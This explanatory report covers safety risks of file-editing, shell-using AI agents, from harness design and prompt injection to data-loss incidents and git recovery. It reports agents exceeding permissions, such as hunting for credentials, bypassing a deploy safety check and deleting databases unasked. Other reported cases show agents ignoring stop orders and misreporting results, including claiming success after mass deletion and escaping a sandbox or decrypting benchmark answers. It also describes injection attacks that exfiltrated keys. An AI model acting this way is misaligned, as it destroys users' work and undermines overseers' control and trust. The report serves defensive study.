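# Safety risks of AI agents that edit files, run shell commands, use version control and handle documents

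## What these agents can do on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Some agents only search the web or answer customers, while others work directly on a person's computer. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, write, change and test software. Claude Cowork, also from Anthropic, does general office work for people who may never have typed a command. Such agents open and rewrite files, start programs, record changes in a project's history and produce Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. They need this access to be useful, but it also means their errors can delete a folder, put a password on a public website or leave a wrong figure in a contract.

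A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness gives the model access to files, runs commands, enforces permissions and keeps the agent loop running.

### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose a user starts an agent in a folder that holds a quarterly report and a spreadsheet, and asks it to update the report's figures from the spreadsheet and then commit the result. The folder is a repository, meaning that the version-control program git keeps a history of it. Committing adds the current state of the files to that history.

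*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness handles a request like this. The harness first assembles a long text for the model: general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, last, the request itself. The model answers with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. Codex's tool for running commands, for instance, takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

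In the example, the first tool call might list the files in the folder. The harness checks the call against its rules. Depending on the settings, it runs the call at once, prompts the user for approval, or has a second model decide. It appends the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The next call runs a short script to pull the numbers out of the spreadsheet, because an Excel workbook is a compressed bundle of files that the model cannot read as plain text. Further calls open the report, replace the old figures and perhaps produce a new PDF. Two git commands select the changed files and commit them. Then the model writes a closing message and control returns to the user. A small job like this might need ten calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

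The text grows with every call. When it nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a user typed "leave last year's folder alone" at the start of a long session, that instruction may be gone by the end.

The model can affect the computer only through the harness, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call the natural place to govern what an agent does. Of the text that the model reads, they treat the user's request, the developer's instructions and the user's private settings as trusted. They treat everything that comes from the repository or from the output of a command as untrusted, which in the example includes every cell of the spreadsheet. Because the model reads both kinds together, they conclude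 that the harness should also treat each tool call as an untrusted request, however sensible it looks.

### Five powers, and why one contains the rest

File editing is the easiest ability to restrict. A harness usually gives the agent separate tools for reading, writing and editing files. Each tool takes a file path, so the harness can check whether the file is in a permitted folder.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can use version control to select changes for a commit, write the commit message, create branches (parallel lines of work) and open pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a shared project. A commit is only on the user's own disk until a push copies it to a server, where other people may read it or build on it.

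Building software means turning source files into a working program. It usually also involves installing packages that strangers wrote and running tests, and all of these steps execute code. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a common program for running Python tests. Pytest loads the project's own modules, so an agent with permission to run the tests also has permission to run whatever code those modules contain.

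Agents often handle documents through skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes ready-made skills for PowerPoint, Excel, Word and PDF on claude.ai and Anthropic's programming interface. Claude Code lacks those four but accepts skills that users write or download. At the start of a session, the model's input includes only each skill's name and description. When a request matches a skill's description, the agent reads the full instructions and runs the accompanying scripts. Only a script's output enters the model's input, so the agent can run code that the model has not read. This matters more in Claude Code, where skills have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, than on Anthropic's programming interface, where they have none. Anthropic advises users to treat a new skill as they would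 new software.

The fifth power is the shell, the program that carries out text commands and can start any other program. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The shell covers the other four powers. Git and the build tools are commands, and the agent reads skills and runs their scripts through the shell. A command can also create, move, overwrite or delete a file without the editing tools.

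Limiting one of an agent's narrower tools does not necessarily limit the agent, because it may be able to do the same thing with another tool. CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues, gives each agent a list of permitted files and commands. Its read permissions restrict the file-reading tool, but the agent can still use ordinary commands to search and list files outside the permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces) for anyone who needs secrecy. Similarly, many users of Claude Code had saved rules such as "always allow Python". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the harness drops such rules when a second model takes over the approvals, because a program that can run any script can do anything the shell can. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules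 will never be complete.

### Whose rights the agent holds

Operating systems assign permissions to accounts, and a program normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it. This applies to a harness on the user's own machine and to every command the harness starts. If the user has logged in to a cloud service and the login key is stored in a file in the home folder, the agent can read the key. If the user has permission to delete the team's shared drive, the agent can delete it too, even if the user only asked for help with a quarterly report.

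Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program can act on a thing just by naming it. Bouras and colleagues connect it to the confused deputy, an old problem in which a program holds someone's authority while another party chooses what to use it on. In these agents, the harness holds the user's rights and the model supplies the names of files and commands. Text from the repository can influence the model's choices, and its writer may have no rights on the machine.

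Products differ in where they run code and what that code can access. The claude.ai website runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access the folders the user has selected and little else. Claude Code and Codex run on the user's machine, and the user or an administrator decides how much to restrict them.

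### Powers that are dangerous together

Suppose the spreadsheet in the example came from a supplier, so someone outside the company wrote part of the model's input. The folder also holds unpublished company figures, and the shell can reach the internet. Each of these conditions is common and tolerable alone. Together they let the supplier, or whoever tampered with the supplier's file, use an instruction hidden in a cell to make the agent send the figures outside the company.

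The combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside is usually called the lethal trifecta, a name from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison's argument is that language models cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves from where it came from. An attacker can therefore plant text that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. To steal data this way, the attacker needs all three parts: private data to take, untrusted content to carry the instruction and an outward channel to send the data through.

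Teaching slides from UT Austin list what counts as private data, untrusted content and outward channels for agents that work on software. Private data includes access keys, files of passwords and unreleased source code. Untrusted content includes project descriptions, bug reports, web pages and the code in other people's packages. An agent can send data out through git push, comments on a pull request or publishing a package, so blocking the web browser is not enough. The slides also point out that the task often makes one of these three unavoidable. An agent that reviews a stranger's code must read that code, so the user has to remove one of the other two, by keeping secrets out of reach or switching the network off.

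Theft is only one kind of harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property from communicating externally to include any change the agent makes, and advises that an unsupervised agent have at most two of the three properties in one session. The agent in the report example would need supervision under this rule because it reads a supplier's file, sees private figures and changes a repository. In Meta's example, an unsupervised coding agent follows the rule by filtering what it reads by author. This is feasible inside one large company but much harder for someone whose work consists of other people's files.

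Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because his own version covered only data theft. In a later update, he objected that Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it takes untrusted input and can change things but sees nothing private. A scenario from Bouras and colleagues supports his objection. A tampered test prints an official-looking note asking for a new signing key in the source code. An agent that complies has read no secret and sent nothing out, but once the key is committed, the attacker can forge logins.

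### Where the harm comes from

Meta states that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. Two Anthropic engineering posts supply most of a wider list of risks that includes these. The March 2026 post on auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, adds the user as a source of danger and groups three of the earlier four reasons under model misbehavior. Together, the posts distinguish five sources of dangerous actions.

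| Source of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | The user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness | A user orders a destructive command without understanding it |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges how far an action reaches | The agent treats a shared resource as a test copy |
| Overeager action | The agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve | The agent uses a password that it happened to find |
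| Outside attacker | Someone plants instructions in what the agent reads, or attacks the software around the model | A project description carries hidden instructions |
| Misaligned model | The model pursues an aim of its own | None seen in practice, according to Anthropic in March 2026 |

An agent makes a mistake when it misunderstands the situation, whereas an overeager agent may have every fact correct but lack permission for what it does. In one entry adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an overeager agent met a login error halfway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other keys that might work. Other entries are harder to classify. Anthropic counts the deletion of branches on a shared server as overeager, although it traces the deletion to a misread instruction, which sounds at least as much like a mistake. Anthropic observes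 that the label makes no difference to a check that blocks actions. It matters more for prevention, because better information helps an agent that has its facts wrong but does little for one that has them right.

An attacker's instructions can also reach the agent through the user. In a planned exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defenses in the model look for departures from what the user wants, and there was none to detect because the request came from the user.

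The statement in the last row of the table, "We don't currently see this in practice", is Anthropic's account of its own models and depends on a judgment about motive. Anthropic adds that it tests every model for the problem before release. Two months later, it reported in its second post that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's git history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic describes the escape as an attempt to be helpful, which may well be right, but a log of the actions would look much the same if the motive were different.

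### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic's May post divides risk into how likely a failure is and what it calls the blast radius, which is the most damage one wrong action could cause, given what the agent can reach. If an action goes wrong with probability *p* and the blast radius is *D*, the expected loss is at most *p* × *D*. It is usually less, because few failures do the worst possible damage.

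The risk of a failure also grows with the number of actions an agent takes. If one call in ten thousand failed, to use an invented rate, and failures were independent, a turn of 200 calls would have about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one failure. Over a week of work, the chance would be higher still.

Better models tend to lower *p*, because weaker ones misread situations and make obvious errors more often. But the improvement is uneven. Anthropic also reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

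*D*, by contrast, has grown, partly because people trust agents with more as they become more reliable. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. A more capable agent can also do more with the access it has. Anthropic gave the size of the blast radius as its reason for not releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Total risk can therefore rise even as failures become rarer. For example, if *p* falls to a tenth of its earlier value and *D* grows a hundredfold, the upper limit on the expected loss grows tenfold.

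A small task does not limit the damage an agent can do. An agent asked to update a report can spoil two files if it is started in a folder that holds only two, but it can reach years of work if it is started in the user's home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports such a case. William Baude, of the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox.

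## How agents delete or damage files without being attacked

Like the law professor, many other users who have reported losing data to an agent lost it without any attacker being involved. This often happens during clean-up, when the agent tries to delete temporary files, test copies or downloads from its own work but deletes something else.

### How a clean-up reaches the wrong files

A request such as "clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files to delete, so the agent has to decide. Sometimes an agent tidies up without being asked. In both cases, it is partly guessing which files to remove. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it.

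An agent can intend to act on the right folder and still run a command on the wrong one, because the shell interprets the path (the text that names a file or folder) before running the command. On a Mac, a tilde by itself stands for the user's home folder. Quotation marks, spaces and brackets can also have special meanings, so one misplaced character may make the command act on a different location.

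The Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* describes a simple case of accidental deletion. The user wanted Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude later read the log at the user's request and found a delete command that listed three project folders and then a tilde, which stands for the home directory. The command therefore covered the desktop, the documents and the Mac's store of passwords.

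Windows adds a difficulty because it has two common shells with different rules for quotation marks, and agents sometimes call one through the other. Several reports come from the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *[Windows] Agent Shell* describes a July 2026 incident in which a backslash just before a closing quotation mark changed a command's target from one folder to the top level of the drive. In *Critical incident*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff warns that a chain of commands can look like a harmless copy and still end in a deletion. It adds that the two shells treat brackets in folder names inconsistently, and that the company is tracking similar reports.

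A user has little time to stop a recursive delete once it starts. The command removes a folder and everything below it, usually without a confirmation prompt or use of the recycle bin. In the July incident, Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in about 40 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice would have lost more than 50,000 files.

When the agent then checks its work, it may check the wrong thing. In the July incident, the agent received an error code and a message that the temporary folder still existed, and concluded that the clean-up had failed. It should have been alarmed that the error output also listed folders at the top of the drive, far outside the target.

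When an agent thinks a deletion has failed, the natural next step is to try something stronger, which is dangerous whether the deletion really failed or is in fact a runaway one. In another Cursor report, *Agent wiped D*, a user asked the agent to delete a desktop program and some downloads from the session. The program was still running, so Windows had locked its files and the deletion failed. The agent then tried a different command with faulty quotation marks, which targeted the whole drive. Only folders in use by running programs survived.

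Testing a safeguard can also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude for a script to clear away the files that agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script would recognize dangerous targets, including the home folder, and it did. But the test's clean-up step reused the variable that held the dangerous target and deleted the home folder. The harness had switched to a weaker model partway through. Tom's Hardware suspects that this contributed, but its only evidence is that the stronger model does better on coding tasks. If the test had used a disposable folder in place of the home folder, the same error would have been harmless with either model.

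### Folders that stand for other folders

Even when an agent has the correct path, a deletion can remove files outside the intended folder if that folder contains links. A symbolic link points to another file or folder, so opening the link opens the other item. Windows also has junctions, which look like ordinary folders but show the contents of another folder elsewhere on the computer. Developers use links to avoid copying large amounts of data. For instance, a test copy of a project can save space by containing a junction to the real data folder.

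When a program deletes a folder that contains a link to another folder, it can remove the link and leave the other folder alone, which is nearly always what the user wants. It can also treat the link as a normal folder and delete the other folder's contents.

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had done the second. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it began by removing the old one.

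Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* gives the technical details. The old test copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which led back to the live project. The agent wrote its own clean-up script in Python and included a guard against following symbolic links. Windows treats junctions as a different kind of link, so the guard did not catch them, and the script went through them into the live files. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second:

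7,332 intended + 48,218 live = 55,550

About 87 percent of the deleted files were therefore live work. The script also deleted the local git repository's object store, where git keeps the contents of every committed version, and its records of branches and their past positions. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 file paths, but the files could not be restored from a list of paths. The local history could not be used for recovery because the script had access to it too.

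The account rests on the developer's own post, which has since disappeared from Reddit, so a second TechRadar article, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, says the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. The mechanism is still believable because ordinary software has made the same kind of error. A bug report for the 3D graphics program Blender, *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences*, describes how importing settings from an older version emptied every file in the folder that a junction pointed to. Unlike ordinary software, an agent may write a new clean-up script for each job, so fixing one script does not fix the next.

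### When the agent reports success

In the September case, the agent at least noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message. A case from October 2026 went worse in this respect. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* relays a report that a Windows 11 user posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The user had asked Claude Code to analyze a machine-learning competition. The harness started several helper agents, and one of them chose to delete temporary files left over from the analysis. Because of a mistake in its command, it deleted 116 GB of the user's personal files and projects, most of it permanently.

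The deletion ran for about 50 minutes, and the user tried to stop it. Claude Code replied that it had stopped the task, but the deletion continued. CNews gives no cause. The harness may have ended the helper agent but not the command the agent had started, since a command runs as a separate program and can keep running after the program that launched it has ended. A stop button needs to end every program the agent started as well as the agent itself.

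Claude Code then checked whether the main personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed. They were empty, but because they still existed, it concluded that nothing was wrong. At the end, it reported that the task had succeeded. Counting the files in those folders before and after would have shown the loss.

According to CNews's headline, the programmer asked for the temporary files to be deleted, but according to the article, the helper agent decided to delete them. So the agent either made a mistake while doing what the user wanted or deleted files when nobody had asked for any deletion.

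The blog post *The Symlink Trap* describes another check that passed for the wrong reason. A clean-up script looked for duplicates by comparing the contents of files and folders, some of which were symbolic links. Reading a link returns the contents of its target, so the links matched their targets and the script deleted them as duplicates. Ten files that git was tracking disappeared.

### Actions that nobody asked for

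Overeager actions can do harm even when every command works as the agent intended. Anthropic adapted several examples from its incident log, including the search for other keys after a login error. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. In a third, a command to deploy new software failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In other incidents from the log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

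In the first three entries, the agent met an obstacle or a gap in the instructions and decided on its own how to proceed. This persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, and a user who finds the job done might never ask how the agent did it. Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. Anthropic does not say how much damage, if any, the logged actions did.

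In April 2026, an AI agent did serious damage at PocketOS, which makes booking and customer-record software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

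The agent needed a key to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Accounts of this key differ. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* describes it as giving access through Railway's interface for AI agents. Crane writes that he created it for Railway's command-line tool, to add and remove web addresses for his services, and the request he reproduces went to Railway's general programming interface. He says that Railway did not limit keys by purpose, so a key for managing web addresses could also delete a live database, and that nothing warned him of this when he created it.

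The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. Crane's customers opened on Saturday morning without records of the people arriving to collect cars. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS got its data back two days later.

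Crane published his post while the data was still missing and after contacting lawyers, and he places most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He also relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. That caution is justified because a model composes such an answer from the text of the conversation, which includes its earlier tool calls and its rules. The answer can be accurate about which command ran but unreliable about why the model chose it. If the agent did make that guess, it was mistaken about what the deletion would affect, as well as overeager.

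An earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs applications online. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted a live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. PocketOS had such a separation nine months later, but it failed because the agent could read a file containing a key to the live side.

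### Why a written instruction is not a limit

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had instructions that should have prevented the deletions. A plain-language instruction is part of the text the model reads, and it only makes some tool calls less likely. Unless the harness has a matching rule, it runs a call that breaks the instruction like any other. Crane makes the same point about the standing instructions that vendors give their models, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing." An enforced limit works outside the model. If the operating system blocks deletions in a folder, or a service rejects a key that lacks the right to delete, the deletion fails regardless of how the instructions are worded.

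Agents also have to interpret their instructions. Cursor's standing rule, as the PocketOS agent quoted it, forbids destructive or irreversible *git commands* unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through a web request is not a git command, though it is far more destructive than most of them. A sensible employee would see that the rule covers it anyway. A model usually will too, but not reliably enough to protect the only current copy of a company's data.

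Orders to stop have the same weakness when they reach the agent as just another message. According to TechRadar, in February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email after a successful trial on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A limit in the harness can therefore fail if its code has a bug, but a vendor can find and fix such a bug.

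An agent can cause harm even when it tries to follow instructions. The developer in the September case had told Claude Code to leave the live files alone, and the guard against symbolic links suggests that the agent was trying to comply but was wrong about what its script would do. Stricter wording could not have corrected that mistake, because the instruction applied to the model and had no effect on a script that was already running. If the operating system had denied the script permission to delete live files, the deletion would have failed at the first junction.

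### How often this happens

Public reports cannot give a failure rate, since nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions ended without trouble. One user's good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* describes Zac, an American mortgage seller who let Claude Code work through the night with its permission prompts switched off. This went well for months, until the agent wrote a faulty command in October 2026 that emptied his main drive. If he had run it on 200 nights without a loss, that record would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent a night, or several lost drives a year.

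The number of news stories is no better a guide. Zac's angry post had nearly a million views when Lautier wrote about it, but a user who quietly restores a folder doesn't make the news. One incident can also produce many articles. Infobae, Centrum.cz and TechRadar all covered the September deletion, relying on the same Reddit post. Users have posted similar complaints about other companies' products, such as *CRITICAL BUG*, about Google's Antigravity, and *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, which opens with a user who lost about 240 GB. The problem is therefore not confined to one vendor, but we can't tell from these complaints whose agent is safest, because the products have different numbers of users doing different work.

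Users sometimes blame an agent for damage that another program caused. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work in a repository every ten minutes, and *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim as fact. The evidence included more than 95 entries in git's log at exact ten-minute intervals, a live demonstration, and a check that seemed to rule out every other program. The user later found that the cause was a tool of their own, which was running on the same machine and kept resetting the folder. Other reports have much less evidence. A later post in the Codex thread describes a friend's Mac whose Documents folder emptied on the day Codex was first installed and used. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause.

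Vendors hold better records, but they seldom publish enough to calculate a rate either. Anthropic tested its model reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. It says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt. It does not say how many sessions it drew them from, so the set does not show how often such actions occur.

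Vendors' records and public reports don't include errors that nobody notices. The user who lost 116 GB could hardly have missed the loss, even though the agent reported success. But someone who lost three old files to the same kind of command, and got the same report, might not find out for years.

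## What version control and backups can undo

Recovering a lost file depends mostly on having another copy that the agent could not reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 31 percent described damage that was easy to repair, for instance with a git command. Another 29 percent described repairs that took real effort, such as restoring from backups. In the remaining 40 percent, some or all of the loss was permanent. People seldom report quick recoveries, so permanent losses likely make up a smaller share of all such accidents.

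### Where git keeps its copies

A file in a repository can exist in up to four places. Git's *Reset Demystified* describes the three on the user's machine. The working files are the ordinary files in the project folder, which people and agents edit. The staging area holds the proposed contents of the next commit, and adding a file copies its current contents there. A commit then saves the staging area as a permanent snapshot. Git keeps the staging area and the commits in a hidden .git folder inside the project. The fourth place is the remote copy, usually on a server, which receives commits only when someone pushes them.

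The agent in the quarterly report example committed its work but never pushed it, so every version of the report was still on one disk.

Git also saves only what someone adds to it, so new files start out untracked. Projects usually also list files for git to ignore, such as password files, local databases and large data sets. Zhong and colleagues point out that the ignored files are often sensitive or large, and that git doesn't cover anything outside the repository. In their study, 42 percent of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm involved files outside the project.

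### What each destructive act leaves behind

Several git commands can discard work. A hard reset moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the project folder match it. A clean deletes untracked files. Deleting a branch removes the name git uses to find a line of commits. A forced push replaces the server's version of a branch with the local one. An agent can also delete the .git folder like any other folder.

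Each row of the table shows the state of a file's newest version, and each column shows one action taken on its own. A clone is a full copy of a repository, including its history.

| Newest version is | Hard reset | Clean | Branch deletion | Forced push | Loss of the .git folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed | Recoverable from the server or git's local log | Unaffected | Recoverable from the server, or from a clone if the server's branch is gone too | Recoverable from any clone that has it | Recoverable from the server |
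| Committed, not pushed | Recoverable from the local log for a limited time | Unaffected | Usually recoverable from the local log for a limited time | Unaffected | Only the version now in the project folder remains |
| Staged | Working file lost; its contents may survive without a name | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Staged copy lost; working file remains |
| Modified, not staged | Lost | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Working file remains |
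| Untracked | Usually unaffected; deleted if in the way of a tracked file | Lost | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Ignored | Usually unaffected; deleted if in the way of a tracked file | Unaffected by default; lost if the command includes ignored files | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Commits are hard to lose because a reset or a branch deletion removes only the name that leads to them. Git keeps a local log, the reflog, of each commit the user has been on. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains how to find the lost commit in this log and attach a new branch to it. If the log is gone too, an integrity check can list commits that nothing points to. But git occasionally clears out old, unreachable data, and by default the log entries for abandoned commits expire after 30 days. The log also stays on one machine, as Flavio Copes' *git reflog* notes, so a fresh clone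 doesn't contain it.

Uncommitted work has much less protection. Git's documentation calls the hard reset one of very few cases in which git destroys data, because it overwrites working files without checking for changes. Staging a new file can put it at greater risk. A message in the mailing-list thread *Git reset --hard with staged changes* describes a new file that survives a hard reset while untracked but is deleted by the next one after the user stages it. The file's contents usually remain in git's store for a while, but without its name. According to Git's manual, a hard reset also deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones.

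A more ordinary command can cause the same loss. Suppose a user spends the morning editing a file, then asks an agent to change one paragraph. The agent makes a poor change and undoes it by restoring the file's last committed version. This also erases the user's edits from that morning, because git has no record of who made which edits.

Users often discard all their local changes by running a hard reset and then a clean, as Coddy, a site that teaches programming, recommends. If an agent does the same to get a "fresh start", only the commits and the ignored files are left.

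An agent that deletes the whole project folder removes the working files, the staging area and the local commits. Only pushed commits survive, which is why the damaged git store mattered so much in the September 2026 loss of 48,218 files. Committing and pushing before starting an agent is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect ignored files or anything outside the repository.

### How git itself does damage

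A push can expose private data. An agent that stages every changed file may commit a file of passwords that nobody put on the ignore list. The commit is harmless while it stays on a private disk, but after a push, everyone with access to the server's copy can read the file, and if the repository is public, so can anyone else.

Deleting a file in a later commit does not remove it from the Git history. Git's documentation gives the example of a large file that a user adds by mistake and removes one commit later. Every later clone still downloads the file, which is about 5 MB, because a clone includes every version of every file. To remove it, the user has to rewrite every commit from the mistake onward and tell all contributors to move their work onto the new history. The same procedure can remove a leaked password from the repository, but not from clones that other people have already made,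 so the owner also has to change the password.

An agent that can read a repository can also read everything anyone ever committed to it, including a key that someone removed years ago. Some Claude models searched git history for the answers to a coding test, and they needed no special access because reading history is a normal part of programming.

Forced pushes endanger other people's work. Normally, git refuses a push that would drop commits from the server's branch. Suppose an agent rewrites its own commits to tidy them while a colleague pushes new work to the same branch. The agent's normal push fails, so it forces the push, which removes the colleague's commits from the server's branch. If someone notices that the commits are missing, they may be recoverable, because, as Atlassian notes, they may still be on someone's machine.

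A safer option, force-with-lease, makes the push fail if the server's branch is not at the commit the sender expects. Git's manual presents it as a remedy for this situation. But unless the command names the expected commit, git checks the server's branch against its local record of that branch. If an agent has just downloaded the colleague's commits but not merged them into its own work, that record is up to date, so the check passes and the push overwrites the colleague's commits.

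Deleting a branch on the server can also affect a whole team. In one entry from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a delete command. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A user who deletes their own branch can usually find its commits in the local log, but that log has no entries for a server branch they never worked on, so they may need to find a colleague who did.

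### Checks before a reset or a push

As of March 2026, the Anthropic model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked forced pushes over existing history and pushes straight to the main branch by default, but allowed pushes to the session's own working branch. Its mistakes were often about whether the user had consented to an action. For example, it classified a forced push as dangerous but treated "Clean up the PR" as permission, though the user had never mentioned forcing the push.

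The reviewer also could not see the results of the agent's tool calls, only the calls themselves and the user's messages, so a hard reset looked the same whether the folder held a day's uncommitted work or none. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes two changes. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer now receives the repository's current status, which lists staged, modified and untracked files. Before a push or a pull request, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that may be routine for the team's private repository would expose the code if it went to a public one.

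The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic gives an internal example in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

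Some evidence suggests that the extra information helps. Anthropic added it, along with rules on handling data, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. That figure covers all the changes together, and Anthropic gives no separate result for accidental resets, so it doesn't show how much lost work the status check prevents.

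Edits made inside the project with the file-editing tools don't go to the reviewer because, according to Anthropic, users can review them through version control. This holds for a file whose latest version is committed. If the agent overwrites an untracked file, or one with uncommitted changes, git has no copy of the overwritten version.

### Copies outside the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. In the PocketOS case, the agent could delete the backups. A backup disk that is permanently attached to the computer has a similar weakness, because a faulty delete command can reach it. It is safer to make backups from a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot access.

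Cloud folders that synchronize between computers copy deletions as well as edits to every machine, so synchronization alone is not a backup. Users can recover lost files from the service's store of deleted files and older versions, but services keep these for a limited time.

File-system snapshots are faster to make and restore. ZFS and Btrfs, two systems for organizing data on a disk, can record the state of a folder or disk without copying everything. Zhong and colleagues see three drawbacks for work with agents. A snapshot of part of the disk covers only locations someone chose in advance. It also mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, so restoring it may discard work the user has done since. And people whose disks use another format have to move their data first.

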